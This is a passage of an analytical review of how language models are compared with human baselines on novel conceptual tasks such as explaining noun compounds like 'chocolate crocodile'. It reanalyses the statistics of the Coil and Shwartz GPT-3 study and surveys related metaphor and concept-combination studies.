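# Comparing language models with people on new conceptual tasks: how knowledge and effort distort the comparison

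## What a human baseline is and when a difference counts as a confound

Researchers often compare a language model's score on a test with a human baseline, which is the score people get on the same test. Some of these comparisons use novel conceptual tasks, which ask for a meaning, a use or an idea that the test-taker has probably not met before. For example, *From chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile* (Coil and Shwartz, 2023) reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 explained new noun compounds better than people did. A noun compound is two nouns used as one expression, such as "chocolate bunny". Most readers have never met "chocolate crocodile", yet they can guess that it means chocolate in the shape of a crocodile. Psychologists use the term conceptual combination for working out what a new pairing of familiar concepts means.

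A careful count can show that graders accepted more of GPT-3's explanations than of the people's, but not that GPT-3 is better at putting concepts together, because the two sides differed in other ways. GPT-3 had learned from a vast body of text. The people were crowdworkers, recruited online and paid a small sum per task, so they earned more by working faster. Coil and Shwartz give both differences as likely reasons for the gap in scores. Each is a confound, meaning a difference other than the one under study that could produce the gap.

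### How people get their score

The result of a human baseline depends on whom the researchers recruit, what instructions, time and pay the participants get, what they may consult, and how the researchers grade the answers and combine everyone's scores into one number.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes one baseline in unusual detail. The foundation, which makes abstract puzzle games for testing people and AI systems, brought 458 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. It paid them about $130 each, plus $5 for every game they solved. Players had one attempt at each game and received the same information as the AI systems.

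Other teams set different rules, especially about what people may look up. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of cognitive abilities, gave 36 students and engineers up to five hours and allowed pen, paper and a calculator, but no search engines or chatbots. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) took its baseline from 424 online fact-checkers, who were paid £15 an hour and spent about three minutes on each question. They could use the internet and even AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. Both results are called human performance, although only the second includes what people could look up online.

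Grading is easy when the answer is a number or a letter, but an explanation of "chocolate crocodile" needs a judge. Coil and Shwartz used a majority vote of three crowdworkers, so the score also depended on the crowdworkers' standards.

A human baseline also depends on how individual scores are combined. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) collected 20 human attempts at each problem. Scores varied widely, which the researchers thought was often because some people tried harder than others, so they used the 80th-percentile score on each problem as the human result. This is a defensible estimate of how an engaged person performs, but most participants scored lower. ARC Prize's figures show that the same players' results can be accurately summarized in very different ways. The foundation describes its games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least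 two people beat each one. Adding up its published results for the 25 public games gives 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or about 42%.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the conditions they worked under and any important differences between their test and the AI's. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* criticizes researchers for treating the machine's score with great suspicion while hardly questioning how the human participants were selected and scored.

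### How a model gets its score

For the model, the tester writes a prompt, which may include worked examples. Coil and Shwartz put ten noun compounds and their meanings before each question. The model then generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, usually with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a good answer on one run and a poor one on the next. The tester sets the amount of randomness and decides whether to score one answer, the average of several, or the best of several. Scoring only the best of n answers is called best-of-n, and it favors the model unless people are scored the same way.

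Adding a few examples to a prompt can reverse a comparison between models and people. Earlier researchers had found that people beat language models at matching verbs to nouns in sentences with nested clauses. Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures*, pointed out that the people had received instructions, 40 practice trials and feedback after every answer, while the models saw only the start of each sentence. The model Chinchilla did worse than chance in two hard conditions when it had no examples, but it made fewer errors than the people in every condition when two example sentences preceded each question. The match is still imperfect, since the people worked in Italian and the model in English, but the result makes it hard to attribute the original gap to a difference in grammatical ability. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands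 mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, showed that a demanding question format can also hide what a weaker model can do.

Testers can now also choose how much computation a model uses. Current models can generate long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and according to *Exstill* (2026) providers offer this as a setting, which for OpenAI's reasoning models runs from none to max. A model's score is therefore hard to interpret without its setting, much as an exam mark is hard to interpret without the time limit. Elicitation is the general term for everything a tester does to get the best out of a test-taker, whether a person or a model, including instructions, practice, pay and time.

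### Knowledge and effort have no common unit

Differences in knowledge access and processing effort cause most of the distortion in these comparisons. Knowledge access is the information a test-taker can draw on from memory, training text, a search engine or another tool. Processing effort is the time and attention a person spends on an item, or the computation a model uses on it. Correcting for these differences would be easier if each could be measured on a single scale.

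The natural measure of knowledge is the number of words encountered. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) puts the training text of one small research model at about 230 billion words, roughly 2,300 times the 100 million or so that a child has met by the age of 13. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) uses a figure of 350 million words for a person of college age, which narrows the gap only a little. But both papers warn against taking the comparison literally. A child hears "bunny" while looking at one, whereas a text model gets only the string of letters. The same number of words can also produce different amounts of knowledge. In *Baby Scale* (2026), models trained on transcripts of speech around young children progressed acceptably on grammar, but more data improved their performance on meaning and world knowledge less than it did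 for models trained on synthetic text.

Effort is also hard to compare. Researchers usually measure people's effort by response time, which does seem to matter. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), participants had to pick the two cards that would test a rule. Most did badly, but those who answered more slowly beat chance when the rule described a realistic situation. Slow answerers may be more careful people, so this doesn't prove that extra time would have helped the rest. Response time is a poor measure of a model's effort because it depends mostly on the hardware. So Andrea de Varda and colleagues, as MIT News reported in *The cost of thinking* (2025), timed people and counted tokens for the models. Problems that took people longer also took models more tokens. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, give the correlation as 0.57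 on average within a type of task and 0.97 across types.

Those correlations are strong, but they only show that the same problems take more effort for both people and models, as long division does compared with short division. They don't establish how many tokens correspond to a minute of human attention. Both measures are also rough. Human response time includes reading time. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that it correlated at 0.67 with the length of the question, an effect the researchers had to remove first. Hu and Wang call token counts a coarse proxy for computation. They also found that the low, medium and high settings of two open models barely changed the number of tokens used on arithmetic, so the name of a setting doesn't measure effort either.

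Effort can also be measured in money or moves. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) cites the ARC Prize Foundation's view that cost per task is the most directly comparable measure of efficiency. Yet the paper's own system cost $38.99 a task in one run and $19.69 in another, probably because of failed calls to an unreliable server rather than the difficulty of the problems. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) counts the moves a player makes in the game and leaves out all internal reasoning. This works for a game, but explaining a noun compound takes a single move for people and models alike, so counting moves can't show a difference in effort.

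### Knowledge of the parts and knowledge of similar cases

A comparison of conceptual combination also has to separate two kinds of knowledge. One is knowledge of the parts, such as that chocolate sets hard in a mould and people eat it, and that a crocodile is a long reptile with many teeth. The other is knowledge of similar cases, such as that shops sell chocolate bunnies. To interpret "chocolate crocodile", a test-taker who knows only the parts has to work out which features of a crocodile could sensibly apply to chocolate, while one who knows about chocolate bunnies can copy the pattern and swap the animal.

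Research on compounds has examples of both judging from what a thing is like and judging from similar cases. Coil and Shwartz describe earlier work on "cactus fish", which people would more likely take to be a spiky fish than a green one, because spikiness is more characteristic of cacti. They also describe a program that judged "glass canoe" plausible because it resembled "glass boat". They guess that GPT-3 had been trained on compounds resembling the ones in the test, even where the exact pairing was rare.

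People also know similar cases. Many have seen chocolate bunnies at Easter, and even "cactus fish" resembles "swordfish" and "zebrafish". The gap between people and models is therefore one of degree, and it probably varies from compound to compound, which makes it hard to remove with a single correction at the end.

### Performance and competence

Linguists have long distinguished between what someone can do and what they do on a given occasion. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky called a speaker's knowledge of a language competence and their actual use of it performance. Memory limits, distraction and slips all affect performance, and Chomsky set them aside as irrelevant to grammar. For example, someone who loses track of a very long sentence still knows the grammatical rules it follows.

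Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, drew on developmental psychology to apply the distinction to machines. Babies stare longer at an object that appears to float, which suggests that they expect it to fall, and that they drop their toys because their hands are clumsy rather than because they don't know that things fall. Removing an obstacle to performance can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for speech, so researchers taught one sign language, and it still failed to acquire the syntax.

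Firestone calls comparisons that make such allowances "species-fair". Researchers can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each side the version of the task that suits it. For example, image classifiers confidently label certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle". People who have to choose from a short list of the same labels agree with the machine more often than expected by chance, even though its answers look absurd without that restriction.

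Firestone was mostly concerned with machines that fail where people succeed, but the same caution applies to the noun-compound study, where people did worse. A crowdworker may give a weak explanation because they can't combine the concepts or because they are hurrying to the next task. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, stress that performance can overstate or understate competence, as when a student cheats on a test or freezes during it. To avoid assuming that a model has human-style knowledge, they define competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard under ideal conditions. They say that limited computation at test time can hide this capacity. In one example, an experimental model gets a fill-in-the-blank question wrong after a few internal steps and right after more of them.

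The distinction handles haste and bad prompts well. It helps less with knowledge, because competence in Chomsky's sense is itself a kind of knowledge. We need a further reason to credit a test-taker for skill at combining concepts but not for having read about chocolate bunnies. Chollet (2019) gives one in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, arguing that a measure of intelligence should control for prior knowledge and experience because it otherwise rewards whoever started with more. Chollet also concedes that the line between an ability to learn and prior knowledge is partly subjective.

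### Three questions a comparison can ask

Whether a difference is a confound depends on the question. "Is the model better than people?" can mean at least three things: who does better under normal conditions, who does better at their best, or who combines concepts better given equal knowledge and effort.

Suppose a publisher wants short explanations of new slang and can either hire crowdworkers or run a model. The publisher needs to know which does better in normal use, so the comparison should include the model's enormous training data and also the crowdworkers' haste, if they would rush at the rates the publisher pays. Someone who wants to know the best each side can do would instead recruit skilled writers, pay them well, give them an afternoon, and run the model at its highest setting. Haste would then be a confound, but the model's training data would not. A psychologist who wants to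 know whether the model combines concepts better than people do has to control for the training data too, since it could produce the whole gap even if both sides were equally good at combining concepts.

| Difference between the two sides | Who does better as normally used? | Who does better at their best? | Who combines better, given equal knowledge and effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learned from far more text | Part of the answer | Part of the answer | Confound |
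| Pay per task makes people hurry | Part of the answer, if people normally do the job on those terms | Confound | Confound |
| The model may search the web and people may not | Confound, unless people normally work without it | Confound | Confound |
| Graders reject sound answers from one side more often | Confound | Confound | Confound |

Researchers disagree about which question deserves the effort, but the one about equal knowledge is the hardest to put into practice. *ARC-AGI-3* tries to equalise knowledge by leaving out letters, numbers and pictures of familiar things, and relying only on basic notions such as objects and gravity. Even this approach can fail if a model has seen similar puzzles in training. The paper reports that Google's Gemini 3, when tested on an earlier puzzle set in the series, used that set's colour code although the prompt didn't include it, and concludes that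 the model had probably met such puzzles in training. Tests with noun compounds can't leave knowledge out in this way, because they depend on what the words mean. An experimenter would need compounds whose parts are well known to both people and models, but whose close relatives are new to both. "Chocolate crocodile" doesn't qualify, because chocolate bunnies are common.

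## The study in which GPT-3 beat crowdworkers at explaining new noun compounds

Coil and Shwartz mainly wanted to know whether a language model that explains noun compounds well works out their meanings or has memorized them. The comparison with people was a side result, and it is based on a single human score.

They began with 110 familiar compounds, such as "access road" and "reflex action", from the dataset of a 2013 research competition. Crowdworkers accepted 95.64% of GPT-3's explanations, but only 65.35% of those from T5, a Google model that the researchers had trained specifically for the task. But familiar compounds often have dictionary definitions, and some of GPT-3's answers read like one, such as its explanation of "reflex action" as "a sudden, involuntary response to a stimulus". The researchers therefore built a second test from rare and new compounds, for which GPT-3 was less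 likely to have a definition to recall.

### How the researchers chose 105 rare compounds

Compounds had to be easy for people to understand and rare on the web or absent from it. Most candidates came from Prajit Dhar and Lonneke van der Plas, who had extracted pairs of nouns from Google's Ngram corpus, a collection of word-sequence counts. They had treated a pair as new if it first appeared there after 2000. That rule wouldn't work for GPT-3, which had learned from more recent text, so Coil and Shwartz counted how often each pair occurred in C4, a very large cleaned collection of web pages, and kept the 500 rarest. They removed names, misspellings and fragments of longer expressions, then kept only the compounds they could interpret themselves, which left 83. They added 22 more from a collection of tweets, where they expected to find compounds made up on the spot.

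"Rare" describes this set more accurately than "new". The researchers allowed each compound from tweets to occur up to 250 times in C4. A person is unlikely to have seen a compound that occurs 250 times in C4, but it may appear many times in the training data of a model that learns from much of the web. C4 was also only a stand-in for GPT-3's training text, which the researchers couldn't inspect and which included books and Wikipedia as well as web pages. The filter was therefore more reliable at selecting compounds unfamiliar to people than compounds unfamiliar to GPT-3.

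In the final selection by hand, the researchers kept only compounds for which they had found a plausible meaning, working without per-item payment to hurry them. So when a crowdworker failed to explain a compound, it probably did have a sensible meaning. People with more time wouldn't necessarily score 100%, though, because the researchers had dropped the compounds they couldn't explain themselves.

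### How each side produced its answers

The study used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on answers that people had written or rated highly. For the worked examples in the prompt, the researchers drew ten familiar compounds at random from the older dataset, each with one explanation. They then added a question in the same form about the meaning of the new compound. They left the randomness setting at its default, at which the model picks each next token at random according to the probabilities it has computed.

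The ten examples GPT-3 saw were probably better than typical crowdworker answers. Crowdworkers had also written the explanations in the older dataset, but Coil and Shwartz cleaned it before use. They deleted 1,960 of the 4,256 explanations (46%) in the portion that supplied the examples. Some of the deleted explanations were wrong. For example, one worker had explained "rubber glove" as something for getting away from rubber, perhaps after reading "rubber" as "robber". Others were what the researchers call catch-all answers, such as "drawing of chalk", which follow a pattern that fits almost any compound and explain very little. The paper mentions no similar cleaning of the people's answers to the new compounds before grading.

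The people worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can post small paid tasks. They earned $0.12 for explaining a compound, or for giving their best guess if they didn't know it. They lived in the US, Canada or the UK, and earlier clients had accepted at least 99% of their work. They also had to pass a qualification task, but the researchers had originally designed it to resemble the job of grading explanations, not writing them.

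Three crowdworkers graded each explanation by majority vote, and they could only mark it as acceptable or not. The researchers had a good reason not to rely on automatic scoring, which mostly rewards similarity to a set of reference answers. On the familiar compounds, it had ranked T5 above GPT-3, while human graders ranked GPT-3 higher. But the graders worked quickly. They earned $0.10 for judging ten explanations of a familiar compound, which the researchers say came to about $15 an hour. At that rate, a grader spent about 24 seconds on the ten, or 2.4 seconds on each. The researchers report using the same method to grade the new compounds.

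### The scores, and whether chance could explain the gap

Graders accepted 83.81% of GPT-3's explanations of the new compounds and 73.33% of the people's. GPT-3 scored about 12 points lower on these than on familiar compounds. People explained only the new ones, so the study doesn't show whether they would also have done better on familiar compounds, or by how much. If crowdworkers under the same conditions had scored 75% on familiar compounds such as "access road", most of their failures on the new ones would have had little to do with combining unfamiliar concepts.

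The paper describes GPT-3 as significantly better than people but reports no statistical test. In the published version's checklist, the entry on error bars is "No response". The calculations below are our own.

Both percentages fit one answer per compound, with 88 acceptable answers out of 105 for GPT-3 and 77 for people. If the two sets of answers were independent samples, the usual test would divide the gap by its standard error:

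$$z = \frac{0.838 - 0.733}{\sqrt{0.786 \times 0.214 \times \frac{2}{105}}} \approx 1.85$$

Here 0.786 is the share of all 210 answers that graders accepted, and 0.214 is the share they rejected. If GPT-3 and people were equally good, a gap this large in either direction would turn up about 6% of the time, slightly above the conventional 5% threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about half a percentage point in people's favor to about 21 points in GPT-3's favor.

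Since both sides explained the same compounds, a paired test makes better use of the data. McNemar's test uses only the compounds on which one side succeeded and the other failed. If there were *d* of these, the test statistic is 11 divided by the square root of *d*, because GPT-3 succeeded on 11 more compounds than people did. This omits the correction that some statisticians apply for small samples. The difference is significant at the 5% level only if *d* is 31 or less, for example if GPT-3 alone succeeded on 21 compounds and people alone on 10.

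The paper doesn't give *d*, but people failed on 28 compounds and GPT-3 on 17, so the two sides differed on at most 45. If their failures were unrelated, they would have shared four or five, *d* would be about 36, and the result would just miss significance at the 5% level. Seven or more shared failures would make it significant, and that could easily have happened, because some compounds are probably hard for everyone. An exact version of the test, which is safer with numbers this small, requires *d* to be 25 or less.

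It's also possible that each compound had several answers. Graders saw five GPT-3 explanations for each familiar compound, and the score of 95.64% fits 526 acceptable answers out of 550. With five answers per new compound, scores of 440 and 385 out of 525 would give the same percentages as 88 and 77 out of 105. Coil and Shwartz also refer to one of GPT-3's responses to "chocolate crocodile", which suggests that there were others. If the 525 answers on each side were independent, *z* would be about 4.1 and chance would be a very poor explanation for the difference. But they wouldn't be, because a model that explains a compound wrongly once is likely to do so again. The strength of the evidence probably lies between these two calculations, and working it out would require the results for each compound.

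### Why people may have scored lower

Besides GPT-3's vast knowledge and the crowdworkers' haste, Coil and Shwartz suggest two other reasons for the result: interpreting a new compound takes people a lot of effort, and graders rejected some reasonable human answers. All four explanations are plausible, but the experiment couldn't separate them because it tested only one group of people and didn't vary their time, their pay or what they or GPT-3 knew.

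The researchers base their point about effort on earlier work by the psychologists Louise Connell and Dermot Lynott, whose participants took longer to interpret a new compound than to judge whether it made sense. Workers paid per task earn less per hour if they think for longer. If the writers also earned about $15 an hour, $0.12 paid for about 29 seconds of reading the compound, thinking of a meaning and typing it. A worker who spent two minutes on each compound would have earned $3.60 an hour. Coil and Shwartz add that workers who have already spent a long time on a compound have a reason to submit whatever they have, since they won't be paid if they skip it.

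The 29 seconds is estimated from average pay, not measured, and we can't tell from it how many answers were worse because workers rushed. Half a minute seems long enough to explain "chocolate crocodile", though perhaps not a more obscure pair. The workers also had a reason to be careful, because too many rejected tasks would push them below the 99% acceptance rate they needed for jobs like this one. The paper's best evidence that such work produces poor answers is the older dataset, where the researchers blame the catch-all answers on the same incentive to submit something. But they mention weak English as another factor, since Mechanical Turk offered no way to select workers by native language in 2013.

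The researchers could have begun to test their conjecture that GPT-3 drew on similar compounds from its training by counting how many closely similar compounds C4 contained for each one in the study. The conjecture would have gained support if GPT-3's lead over people was largest for compounds with many similar ones, and lost support if the lead was just as large for compounds with hardly any. The paper reports only overall scores for GPT-3 and for people.

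The researchers checked the grading by reading a sample of the human explanations. They found a "non-negligible number" that were reasonable, though not the best possible, but that graders had marked as incorrect. They don't say how many. With one answer per compound, graders rejected 28 human answers, and re-marking 11 of them as correct would erase GPT-3's lead. Re-marking only two would raise the unpaired test's probability from 6% to about 12%. A majority vote only partly protects against such mistakes. If each grader independently had a 30% chance of rejecting a particular sound answer, the majority would still reject it about 22% of the time.

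However, a fair re-marking would cover GPT-3's 17 rejected answers too. If graders had wrongly rejected 40% of the failures on both sides, correcting this would give people about 88 acceptable answers and GPT-3 about 95, so the gap would shrink but remain. Strict grading can explain the whole gap only if it lowered people's scores more than GPT-3's. That might have happened if people wrote short or awkward explanations of sensible ideas while GPT-3 wrote fluent ones, especially with graders who spent a few seconds on each answer. The paper mentions a reading of a sample of the human answers but not of GPT-3's, so it provides no evidence either way.

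### Whether GPT-3 copied its answers from the web

GPT-3's failures led Coil and Shwartz to suspect that it was repeating its training text. One of its explanations of "chocolate crocodile" was "A large, aggressive freshwater reptile native to Africa", which describes a crocodile but leaves out the chocolate. They compared GPT-3 to a student who doesn't know the answer and writes down everything they remember about the topic.

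To measure copying, the researchers split GPT-3's explanations into sequences of three, four and five words and looked for each sequence in C4. For example, "chocolate shaped like a crocodile" contains three sequences of three words: "chocolate shaped like", "shaped like a" and "like a crocodile". The table shows how many of the sequences occurred in C4.

| GPT-3's explanations | Three words | Four words | Five words |
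|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar compounds, accepted | 58% | 35% | 11% |
| Familiar compounds, rejected | 54% | 25% | 6% |
| New compounds, accepted | 53% | 30% | 12% |
| New compounds, rejected | 66% | 43% | 24% |

These percentages come from the paper's chart, where the overlap ranges from 6% to 66%. The paper's text gives a range of 34–94%, apparently by mistake, since those are the chart's lowest and highest shares of sequences that never occurred in C4. The shares that rise with length must be the ones for unseen sequences, because GPT-3 copied longer sequences less often, as correctly stated in the text.

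For new compounds, rejected explanations overlapped with the web more than accepted ones at every length, while for familiar compounds the reverse was true. This makes sense if GPT-3 sometimes recalled a stored definition, because a definition of "reflex action" explains that compound, but a definition of "crocodile" doesn't explain a new compound containing the word. The figures for rejected answers come from few explanations, though, since graders rejected only about 24 of GPT-3's answers on familiar compounds and 17 on new ones, the latter with one answer per compound.

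The researchers make another comparison, which is weaker than it looks. Among the sequences in GPT-3's answers that also appeared on the web, 97% came from correct answers when the compounds were familiar, but only 80% when they were new. GPT-3 was correct more often on familiar compounds, so we would expect about 96% and 84% even if copying had no connection with being right, assuming right and wrong answers were about equally long. Most of the difference therefore reflects GPT-3's higher accuracy on familiar compounds, which the scores already showed.

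In the paper's conclusion, the researchers attribute GPT-3's success on new compounds largely to copying definitions or parts of definitions. This is hard to reconcile with their own data. In the accepted explanations of new compounds, 70% of four-word sequences and 88% of five-word sequences didn't occur in C4, and the researchers observe that the word sequences in these answers tended not to appear on the web. About half of the three-word sequences did occur in C4, but many of those could be ordinary phrases such as "shaped like a", which almost anyone might use to describe a chocolate crocodile. The researchers are more careful in the abstract, where they say only that repeating training text helps less with new compounds.

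The figures would have been easier to interpret with a count of the same sequences in the crowdworkers' explanations, because people's sentences also overlap with existing text. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) compared text from several models with human-written Wikipedia text. About 69% of the three-word sequences in the human text had already occurred in the models' training data, compared with 78–83% of those in the models' text. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) used newer human writing for comparison and found that the models' text was less novel for sequences of more than four words, but slightly more novel for shorter ones. These studies show that a large overlap in short sequences is normal for human writing, but their percentages can't serve as a baseline for noun compounds because they used other models, longer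 texts and different collections.

A low overlap also doesn't show that GPT-3 reasoned from the meanings of the two nouns. If it adapted "chocolate shaped like a bunny" from its training text, the resulting five-word phrase might still be new to the web. The search for repeated wording couldn't detect this kind of borrowing, which the researchers' conjecture about similar compounds would lead us to expect. The copying analysis therefore provides little evidence for or against that conjecture.

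### How later researchers have used the result

Later descriptions can make the result sound firmer than it was. *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models* (2025) says of what is evidently the same study that a model outperformed humans on novel compounds and showed good generalization. The summary omits that the humans were crowdworkers on piece rates, and its praise for generalization is nearly the opposite of the original paper's conclusion about copying. Yet the 2025 researchers did consider human effort in their own work, dropping a measure from an earlier creativity test because they suspected that people hadn't really tried to produce all ten answers it asked for.

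Researchers can no longer repeat the comparison exactly through OpenAI's public service, since the company announced that it would withdraw text-davinci-002 from January 4, 2024. They could still ask better-paid graders to re-mark the original explanations, or give the 105 compounds to people with more time, but they would have to compare any new human answers with GPT-3's old ones or use a different model. The choice of model would affect the result, because GPT-3 is several generations old, and in *ChatGPT, what is a 'Glasanwalt'?* the later GPT-4o interpreted artificial German compounds very well.

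## Other tests on new word combinations and metaphors

GPT-3's lead over crowdworkers would mean more if models kept it when researchers changed the task, the graders or the people, but results vary in the other studies of new word combinations and metaphors. GPT-4 beat college students at interpreting lines of poetry. Five students beat OpenAI's o1 on two of three tasks, but lost on all three when the researchers counted only the best of five answers from o1. Several other studies can't show whether models or people do better, because the researchers treated people's answers as the correct ones or didn't test people.

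### Whether models interpret compounds as people do

*Systematicity in GPT-3's Interpretation of Novel English Noun Compounds* (Li, Carlson and Potts, 2022) tested GPT-3 on a task much like the one in the chocolate crocodile study. The 38 new compounds, such as "stew skillet" and "swamp squash", came from a 2019 experiment by Levin and colleagues, who had collected 798 explanations from people. People tended to explain a man-made thing by how someone makes or uses it, and a natural thing by an essential property such as where it grows. Li and colleagues collected 456 explanations from GPT-3, using three prompts and four levels of randomness, and sorted them into the same categories. With the best settings, GPT-3's mix of categories correlated with the human mix at 0.93.

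That figure shows that GPT-3 gave similar types of explanation in similar proportions, but not that any particular explanation was good. The closest measure of quality is the share of answers that coders rejected because they were unintelligible or didn't treat the compound as a kind of its second noun. Coders rejected about 18% of the human answers. They rejected 0–5% of GPT-3's answers when the prompt included three worked examples, 11–29% when it used the same question that people had answered, and 29–37% when it gave only the compound and the word "Explanation". The paper describes GPT-3's rate as much lower than the human one, which is true only with the examples. Those examples were human explanations of the most common type for their compound, so they also showed GPT-3 how people usually answer.

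In another experiment, Li and colleagues tried to stop GPT-3 from using its knowledge of similar cases. They defined two random strings of letters, for example one as a tropical yellow fruit and the other as a piece of furniture, and asked what the combination would be. The correlation with the human pattern fell to 0.105. About 30% of the discarded answers had the nouns the wrong way round, so that a banana table became a kind of banana. This suggests that GPT-3 had relied on familiar words in the easier version. But no people took the version with random strings, so the 0.105 compares GPT-3's answers about strings like "gmtomflxri" with people's answers about familiar words, as in "stew skillet". Many people would probably find the random strings confusing too.

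Two later studies also used human judgments as the standard. *Conceptual Combination in Large Language Models* (2025) examined the internal representations of two older models, BERT and Llama-2-13b, instead of their answers to questions. The researchers replaced a compound such as "snowman" with a paraphrase such as "man made of snow" and measured how much the representation changed. It changed less for paraphrases that people had rated as plausible, but this relationship was much weaker for new compounds, and simpler models that predate large language models did better. *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (2024) tested new adjective-noun pairs and found that models could generalize to them without reproducing the full spread of human answers.

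### Applying a familiar relation to a new compound

In *Can Large Language Models Interpret Noun-Noun Compounds?*, Rambelli, Chersoni and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to reasoning from similar cases. They replaced one noun in familiar compounds with a broader term, so that "birthday cake" became "birthday dessert" or "event cake". A model had to choose the paraphrase that kept the original relation, which for "birthday dessert" was a dessert intended for a birthday. Each of the 64 new compounds occurred fewer than 30 times in a large web collection.

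The researchers report serious limitations, but they tested three small open models from 2023, each with 7 billion parameters, and the results varied widely between them. With one worked example in the prompt, Mistral chose the expected paraphrase for 58% of the compounds with a new first noun and 47% of those with a new second noun. It scored 59% on familiar compounds, so a new first noun made almost no difference, although the two sets contained different mixes of relations. Llama-2 fell from 41% on familiar compounds to about 15% on new ones. Falcon scored 15% on familiar compounds, where guessing among the nine options would have scored 11%, and scored even lower on new ones.

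Rambelli and colleagues didn't test people, and some of their questions suggest that people might not score near 100%. They derived "apple parcel" from "apple orchard", so the expected meaning was a parcel that produces apples, but many people would probably think of a package with apples in it. Mistral lost a mark for describing a "glove container" as a container intended for gloves, because the expected answer was a container that contains gloves. The researchers acknowledge that a compound can have several acceptable relations and that they allowed only one.

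### Judging whether a noun pair makes sense

*The Two Word Test* (Riccardi and Desai, 2023) comes closest to reversing the chocolate crocodile result. Models rated 1,768 noun pairs from 0 (makes no sense) to 4 (makes complete sense). Many pairs were ordinary phrases such as "beach ball", and many others were phrases of this kind with the words swapped, such as "ball beach". In April 2023, GPT-4's ratings differed significantly from the human ratings on 23% of the pairs, compared with 43% for Google's Bard and 49% for GPT-3.5.

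The human ratings came from *Noun–noun combination* (Graves, Binder and Seidenberg, 2012), in which 150 psychology students each rated 432 pairs online for course credit. *Understanding Karma Police*, a later analysis of the same ratings, points out that the students had probably never come across the reversed pairs and so had to work out their meanings. These pairs weren't necessarily new to a model, though. In a 2006 Google count of text on the web, the median reversed pair occurred about 400 times, although in some of those cases the two words may have been next to each other by chance.

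Riccardi and Desai compared the models' performance on the Two Word Test with that of 1,000 simulated participants, because no student had taken the test as the models did. They based the simulation on the average and spread of students' ratings. A model failed a pair if its rating had less than a 5% chance of coming from the human distribution. The simulated participants' ratings were drawn from that same distribution, so they could fail only about one pair in twenty. A real student who was generous to every odd phrase would have failed far more often, but the simulation leaves out such habits. Graves and colleagues had also removed eight students, most of them because their ratings agreed unusually poorly with everyone else's. This is a sensible way to catch careless raters, but it means a person could be excluded for the kind of unusual judgment that counted as failure for a model.

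The researchers also tried a simpler version with only two answers, "makes sense" and "nonsense". On the pairs that people had agreed about most, GPT-4 would rank a sensible pair above a nonsensical one about 90% of the time. The paper still calls GPT-4 significantly worse than people, although people never took this version. The statistical test behind this claim compares how many pairs GPT-4 accepted with how many the students' ratings implied it should accept, so a model could match that total exactly and still be wrong about most of the pairs.

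In September 2024 the group published a later version in the journal *Scientific Reports*, according to the University of South Carolina. It added newer models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The group wrote in the Sun Journal that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did best on the two-answer version but still scored well below people. It attributed the low scores mostly to models judging too many pairs meaningful, and acknowledged that a beach covered with balls could be called a "ball beach".

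That concession helps to explain why models look different in the two kinds of study. Someone who has to explain "chocolate crocodile" gets credit for finding a meaning in an unlikely pair, but the same habit produces errors on the Two Word Test. Haste also affects the human results differently. A crowdworker who rushes an explanation lowers the human score, whereas a student who hastily clicked 0 for "ball beach" helped to make 0 the right answer.

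### Literary metaphors

GPT-4 did better on a test where both it and people wrote interpretations for other people to judge. *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors* (Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak, 2024) used metaphors from Serbian poetry translated into English. Human judges who didn't know an AI was involved rated GPT-4's interpretations above those of college students. A literary critic also rated its interpretations of several new English poems as good or excellent.

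This is the clearest sign that the result with GPT-3 wasn't limited to noun compounds or to crowdworkers. Judges who don't suspect that an AI system wrote an answer can't mark it up or down for that reason, but they can still prefer fluent prose, as the graders of noun compounds may have done. Using Serbian poems made it less likely that GPT-4 had been trained on the English wording, but its training data still included far more poetry and criticism than any student had read.

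### Five students against models up to o1

Song, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?*, provide the most detailed comparison. Their dataset, CCPT, concerns what happens to a thing's properties when concepts combine. An apple on a toothpick is unstable, although neither apples nor toothpicks usually are. The researchers call this an emergent property. A canceled property is one that disappears, as crispness does in a rotten apple. They set three writing tasks:

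- give an emergent property of a phrase (200 questions);
- give a canceled property of a phrase (167 questions);
- complete a phrase so that it gains a stated property, for example by turning "apple" into "blue apple" to make it rare (167 questions).

The phrases came from comparisons in books, Wikipedia, Reddit and other text, such as a description of an economy "as unstable as an apple on a toothpick". Song and colleagues removed common expressions, and the remaining phrases were much less predictable than familiar ones. But if a model was trained on the same sources, its training data might include the original sentences, which state the emergent properties.

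The human scores come from five native English speakers recruited on a university campus. The students heard a spoken introduction to conceptual combination, received the test sheets by email and worked wherever and whenever they liked, so they could have looked things up. They reported taking 25 to 45 minutes per 30 questions, or 50 to 90 seconds per question. They earned about 47 cents a question, or $19 to $34 an hour, whereas Coil and Shwartz paid their crowdworkers 12 cents per compound. The students still had an incentive to hurry, because the payment for each sheet was fixed and a sheet of 200 questions took roughly three to five hours.

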